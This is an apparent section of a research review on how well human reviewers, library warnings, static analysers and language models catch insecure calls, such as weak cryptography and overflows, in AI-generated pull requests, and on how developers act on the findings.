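Unclear responsibility also came up in the survey by Rahman and colleagues, more often for AI-written pull requests than for human-written ones. Of the 2,590 developers surveyed in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 82% had used AI to review code, and four in five of those did so at least half the time. Interviews suggested that the growing number of pull requests had led people to use it. A review recorded under a person's name may therefore be partly a model's work.

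### What field data leave out

Comparing human and model-generated code requires knowing which is which. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) notes that developers often mix the two and don't always say when they used AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* could trace AI use in 17% of pull requests in AI organisations' public repositories by the end of the study period, and describes this as a minimum. The "human" group in such studies therefore contains an unknown amount of model-generated code, which makes the groups look more alike than they are. Developers who disclose their use of AI may also be more careful than those who don't, or reviewers may check their code more carefully.

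The number of flaws that reviewers miss is also unknown. If reviewers on a real project object to 10 insecure calls, the code might have contained 12 or 200, and the only way to find out is to search the approved code for the rest.

Results from public projects also may not apply to companies, because a volunteer maintainer can ignore a stranger's change, whereas an employee usually has to deal with a colleague's. The company that He and colleagues studied was not typical either. It was enthusiastic about AI and did not limit spending on coding tools, so its reviewers may have faced a steeper rise in volume than most.

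### Too little time and too little knowledge

A reviewer can miss an insecure call because nobody gave the line a proper look, or because the person who looked didn't recognise the problem. Field studies mostly measure the first and experiments the second. A rough calculation shows how the two combine. In the MD5 experiment by Braz and colleagues, 21% of reviewers caught the flaw without a security instruction and 61% with one. Multiplying these rates by the share of pull requests that get a proper look gives the share of such flaws that human review would catch:

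| Which of the company's reviews count as a proper look | Share of pull requests | Caught without instruction | Caught with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any human review, before | 89% | 19% | 54% |
| Any human review, by April 2026 | 68% | 14% | 41% |
| Only reviews with a comment, before | 39% | 8% | 24% |
| Only reviews with a comment, by April 2026 | 21% | 4% | 13% |

The figures are illustrative because they apply results from one experiment to a company that took no part in it. They also assume that each change has one reviewer and that flawed changes are as likely to be reviewed as others. If any human review counts, reviewing every pull request would only raise the share of flawed changes caught without an instruction from 14% to 21%, because most misses come from reviewers who look and don't object. If only reviews with a comment count, the lack of a proper review matters much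 more.

More flaws get through as the volume of code grows, even if reviewers stay equally good. With 3.1 times as many pull requests and the same share of flawed ones, the number of missed flaws would rise about 3.3-fold on the more generous assumption, almost entirely because there is more code. Some projects grow much faster than this company's. According to *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Claude added nearly 500,000 lines to one Anthropic repository within a few weeks, more than 3,000 times the 160 lines that participants read in the MD5 experiment.

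The two limits are partly connected, because a reviewer who doesn't know what a call does can look it up only if they have a few minutes and a reason to suspect the line.

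## Whether warnings, checkers and model reviewers catch what people miss

Software can flag an insecure call that a reviewer doesn't recognise. The researchers who ran the puzzle experiments concluded that developers need tools that do this, because experience did not seem to protect them. But they didn't test any tools, so their conclusion needs separate evidence that tools find the calls people miss and that people then act on the findings.

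### Warnings built into the library

Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018), in *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too*, modified PyCrypto, a Python encryption library, so that it printed a warning when a program used a weak option such as ECB mode or MD5. The warning showed the line and the risk, and included secure code to copy and instructions for turning the message off.

The researchers recruited Python developers without mentioning security and randomly gave them the ordinary library or the modified one. Participants had to encrypt a text, and to generate a key and store it in a password-protected file. The 53 people in the final analysis had been developing software for almost 16 years on average. The scenario did hint at security by describing users whose devices might be confiscated and hacked.

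In the group with the modified library, 50.7% of solutions were secure, compared with 26.9% in the other group. The effect is clearest in the cases where a participant's code contained a weakness that the warning covered:

| Library | Cases with a covered weakness | Later made secure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no warning | 22 | 1 |
| Modified, with warning | 11 | 8 |

Developers who saw no warning improved insecure but working code in only 1 of 22 cases. Those who saw one fixed the code in 8 of 11 cases (73%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 43% to 90%). A larger share of people dropped out of the group whose modified library gave warnings (90 of 115) than out of the other group (34 of 62), but only five of those 90 had seen a warning. Even if all five had ignored it, the success rate would be 8 of 16, still far above the rate without warnings.

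The warning probably worked so well because, besides drawing attention, it identified the developers' algorithm as weak and gave an alternative, which a general checklist does not do.

The warning's main limitation was that it appeared in only half of the 22 cases where participants in the warning group produced insecure code. For example, the modified library did not check for a predictable initialization vector.

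The participants were also writing the code themselves and saw a warning once or twice, while a reviewer might see hundreds. A reviewer reading a pull request would see the warning only if it appeared in the test output. *Listen to Developers* (2020) later revised the warning design with help from developers, because earlier versions relied on security experts' opinions and on research about warnings for ordinary users.

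### How a static analyser finds a misuse

A static analyser can check a change before anyone runs it. Most analysers for cryptographic misuse contain a list of rules about particular functions. They search the program for calls to those functions, work out which values can reach each call, and compare the values with the rules. In this example, the value and the call are in different classes:

```java
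class Settings {
    static final String CIPHER = "AES";
}

class Exporter {
    Cipher create() throws Exception {
        return Cipher.getInstance(Settings.CIPHER);
    }
}
```

A text search for `getInstance("AES")` would find nothing. An analyser that follows values between classes can trace `Settings.CIPHER` back to `"AES"` and apply a rule that a missing mode means ECB. The analyser has an advantage over the reviewer if a pull request changes only `Exporter`, because the reviewer doesn't see the value.

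In *Automatic Detection of Java Cryptographic API Misuses*, Zhang, Kabir and colleagues compared six such tools on three collections of test programs and found that none was best overall. They used the F-score, which combines the share of flaws a tool finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. Xanitizer had the highest F-score on two of the collections, with 100% on one and 72% on the other.

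An analyser can't report a misuse for which it has no rule. Andersson and Monperrus identified 14 types of cryptographic misuse in Go and checked which ones their four tools covered. Gopher is a research tool built for this purpose, while the others look for security problems in general:

| Tool | Types covered | Constant keys | Weak algorithms | Median time per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 13 | Yes | Yes | 63 seconds |
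| Gosec | 6 | No | Yes | 29 seconds |
| CodeQL | 5 | No | No | 219 seconds |
| Snyk Code | 4 | No | Yes | 16 seconds |

None of the three general tools checked for constant keys in Go, although these were the second most common misuse in the large count of Android apps. One likely reason is the work of writing cryptographic rules, which have to name a particular library's functions and acceptable values, and of revising them when standards change. General-purpose analysers also have to cover many other kinds of error, often in many languages.

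More rules can also mean more false alarms. Gopher flagged several ordinary hash calls for having too short a key, although those calls did not need a key. Its developers had chosen to interpret the rule broadly, which catches more real problems but gives people more reports to check.

Agreement between tools is only a partial guide to whether a warning matters. Andersson and Monperrus checked five reports about insecure connections that all four tools had made, and all five were correct. But of five short keys that three of the tools reported, four were harmless because they were in mock or example code, even though the tools had recognised the pattern correctly.

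This may be why clear successes are rare in the research literature. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026) reviewed 246 security analysers, of which only 11.8% were claimed to have found at least one exploitable flaw.

### Flaws that six tools missed

The most striking result against static analysers comes from *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026). Blain and Noiseux founded a company that develops a competing analyser, COBALT. They had five models write 250 programs from 50 prompts. COBALT reported a problem in 162 of these, and in 90 cases it backed the report with a formal proof from Z3, a program that solves logical constraints to find a specific input that triggers the flaw.

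Many of the proofs concern memory requests like this one in C:

```c
int *buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

Each number takes four bytes. If the computer stores the size in 32 bits, any result of 2³² or more wraps around to a smaller number. For *n* = 2³⁰ + 1, the program needs 4 × (2³⁰ + 1) = 2³² + 4 bytes but requests only 4. It then has room for one number but needs room for more than a billion.

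Six widely used analysers together missed 88 of the 90 proved flaws (98%). Semgrep flagged the programs with the other two, but only because of an unrelated risky function.

The 98% miss rate for the six tools covers only flaws that COBALT identified, which are the kind it was designed to find, so it doesn't measure how many security flaws the tools miss overall. Semgrep and another tool, Bandit, flagged 19 programs, and the published totals imply that COBALT had reported only 11 of them. The proof above also assumes 32-bit sizes. Most current computers use 64 bits for this calculation, so the same value of *n* would not cause an overflow on them.

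The result also has little bearing on MD5 or ECB, which an analyser can recognise from the value passed to a function. An unchecked memory request is more like the cases where models sometimes leave out a protection. Finding such omissions requires reasoning about every possible input, which most analysers do only to a limited extent.

### Models reviewing code

Blain and Noiseux then asked each model to review its own flawed programs. The models identified 70 of the 89 programs (78.7%) as vulnerable. Mistral Large identified all 17 of its own, while GPT-4o identified 12 of 18. All five models are now old.

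The researchers interpret this as evidence that models can detect flaws that they still produce. But every program in the test was flawed, so the test didn't measure false alarms. A model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%, and a tendency to do so may partly explain Mistral Large's perfect score. A model may also have received credit for calling a program vulnerable because of a different, nonexistent flaw.

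Other evidence shows that models do raise many false alarms. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) asked leading models from early 2026 to classify single functions and found false alarm rates from 15% to 46%. The specialised security model that the paper promotes had a rate of 9.7%.

When flaws are rare, false alarm rates like these can make most warnings false. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 changes contain a flaw and that a model detects 80% of them, or 40. With a false alarm rate of 15%, it would also flag about 143 of the 950 changes without a flaw, so only 22% of its warnings would be real. With a false alarm rate of 46%, only 8% would be real.

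*Secure Coding with AI* (2025) tested models on more realistic code, taken from conversations that developers had with ChatGPT and then shared. The researchers ran four static analysers on 2,315 files in C, C++ and C#, selected 114 files for closer study and confirmed 56 vulnerabilities by hand. They asked models to find and repair these, after a smaller experiment the year before:

| Model | Date of test | Detected | Repaired |
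|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2024 | 18 of 32 | 17 of 32 |
| GPT-4.1 | September 2025 | 46 of 56 | 42 of 56 |
| GPT-5 | September 2025 | 44 of 56 | 44 of 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | September 2025 | 45 of 56 | 43 of 56 |

*Can AI find and repair insecure code?*, the researchers' post on Springer Nature's research community, summarises this as a rise from about 50% to 75–80%. The 2025 models still detected 75% to 82% on the older part of the collection, so the improvement doesn't come only from the added files. Three of the 56 flaws involved weak cryptography or hashing. All three newer models found each of them, but three cases are too few to establish a rate.

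A static analyser had already flagged every confirmed flaw, so the experiment couldn't test whether models find problems that analysers miss. The models reported additional problems in all the files, but the researchers didn't check whether these were real. GPT-5 reported four kinds of weakness in a file that contained only a harmless line writing a fixed message to an error log. The prompt told the models that they must find security issues, which may have encouraged such reports.

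A model reviewer could also miss the same flaws as the model that wrote the code. In 2024, GPT-4o detected 8 of 10 flaws in code that users supplied, but 10 of 22 in code that ChatGPT generated. That gap could be due to chance. It was smaller for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, and reversed for Claude Opus 4.1.

### Results from late 2026

Newer systems do much better, partly because they test possible vulnerabilities before reporting them. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) surveys results up to November 2026 from agents that search real software for vulnerabilities. Independent firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 findings they assessed from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. A security firm confirmed 96% of the findings from Aikido Attack, a commercial agent. On one production codebase, 94.5% of the reports produced with the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro were correct.

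Many of the vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview found were in code that experts had examined for years. This is the clearest evidence that a model can catch what human reviewers miss.

These percentages are the share of reports that are correct, not the share of flaws found. Lbath and colleagues chose this measure because nobody knows how many flaws remain in real software. If an agent makes ten reports about a project with 200 flaws and nine are correct, it scores 90% but has found only 4.5% of the flaws.

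The quality of reports also depends on how people use the models. The share of reports that were confirmed ranged from about 5% at the curl project in 2025 to 97% at wolfSSL.

It is less clear how well these results apply to insecure cryptographic calls in a pull request. An agent can prove a memory flaw by making the program crash, but ECB mode doesn't cause a crash, and whether it exposes anything depends on the data. An agent that searches a whole project may also do far more work than a model that comments on one change. Older comparisons on cryptographic misuse, summarised by Andersson and Monperrus, found that models covered more types of misuse than static analysers but raised more false alarms.

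Combining model review with static analysis may work better than either alone. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) had four Claude models write Python programs, a model review them, and the original model repair them. Two static analysers then reported 42% fewer problems on average, and 57% fewer when the repairing model had also received the analysers' reports. This comparison somewhat favours the combined method, because the same analysers measured the outcome. With or without those reports, 15% to 22% of the repairs introduced a new type of finding, so repairs need checking too.

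### Why the scores do not rank people against tools

It is tempting to put the detection rates in order and conclude that models beat people and people beat static analysers. But the rates depend heavily on who chose the flaws:

| Reviewer | Flaws | How researchers chose them | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without a security instruction | MD5 in registration code | Planted one known weakness | 21% |
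| People with a security instruction | The same | The same | 61% |
| Six static analysers together | Proved flaws in model-written programs | COBALT had found them | 2% |
| Five models, each reviewing its own code | Almost the same set | The same | 79% |
| Four static analysers together | Confirmed flaws from ChatGPT conversations | These analysers had found them | 100% |
| Three models from 2025 | The same | The same | 79–82% |

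Static analysers score 2% in one row and 100% in another, although both tests used Semgrep, Flawfinder and Cppcheck. The 100% is true by definition, because that test included only flaws that triggered at least one of its four tools. According to the published results, Flawfinder found 25 of the 56 flaws, Snyk 17, Semgrep 14 and Cppcheck 9. Only seven flaws triggered more than one tool.

The human scores are just as specific to their task. Whether reviewers noticed MD5 may not predict whether they would notice an SQL injection or an overflowing memory request. The models were also asked to look for security problems, whereas one group of reviewers had to notice the flaw without being asked.

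A fair comparison would test people, analysers and models on the same mix of sound and flawed changes, with flaws that none of them helped choose. It would count false alarms as well as detections, and would also test people working with the tools, since that is how a company would use them.

### What people do with a finding

A correct warning helps only if someone acts on it. Zhang and colleagues ran their six tools on 200 Apache projects and sent the maintainers of 35 projects reports on 57 of the vulnerabilities the tools flagged. In 30 of the 47 responses, the maintainers rejected the report, and in the other 17 they said they were willing to address it. Developers replaced the call as the tool recommended in only nine cases.

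The maintainers understandably objected that some suggested fixes were vague or incomplete, and that some reports concerned test code or uses unrelated to security. They also wanted evidence that an attacker could exploit the problem. Similarly, maintainers judged most of the problems reported by Wickert and colleagues to be harmless.

Gorski and colleagues' participants were much more willing to change their code. They received the warning while writing it, with a replacement ready to copy and no other software depending on their choice. By contrast, a maintainer who changes the encryption in an old project may make existing files unreadable. The difference suggests that warnings are more effective before a merge than years afterwards, although the two studies differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of timing.

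The most relevant evidence on reviewers is the experiment in which model-written comments helped experts find more minor problems but did not increase the number of serious problems they found. According to *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, the comments also didn't save time or make the experts more confident. A review assistant can therefore draw reviewers' attention to minor problems instead of serious ones.

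There is less evidence about what reviewers do when a tool reports nothing. Automation bias would lead them to treat a clean report as proof that the code is secure. Fulton and colleagues observed something similar with testing, where most participants who could run the code moved on once it ran successfully. But no published experiment appears to have compared reviewers given a clean security report on a flawed change with reviewers given no report.

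Earlier reports can also influence models. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites a study in which all eight models tested were susceptible to context such as a statement that an earlier analysis had marked the code safe or vulnerable.

### What the reviewer still has to judge

Deciding which warnings matter can take more effort than running the tools. *Secure Coding with AI* describes checking the analysers' warnings by hand as the main bottleneck of the study. The checking required security knowledge, and many of the code fragments lacked the surrounding project that would have shown whether a warning was justified.

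Reviewers who miss insecure calls because they lack the knowledge to spot them may also struggle to judge warnings about them. A developer who thinks MD5 is a good choice for passwords might dismiss a correct warning as a false alarm. But the warning gives them something to look up, which is easier than noticing the problem unprompted. None of these studies measured how well ordinary reviewers separate real warnings from false ones.

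Models are taking over part of this work. The agents that Lbath and colleagues surveyed can confirm or reject a suspected vulnerability without human help. A model with access to the whole project can often determine whether a hash protects passwords or only detects accidental changes.

Some of the necessary facts are not in the project. If a tool flags `Cipher.getInstance("AES")` in an export function, the code may not show whether the exported files will contain medical diagnoses, who could get hold of them, or whether a partner's old system can read any other format. A reviewer who knows the product may know the answers or whom to ask.
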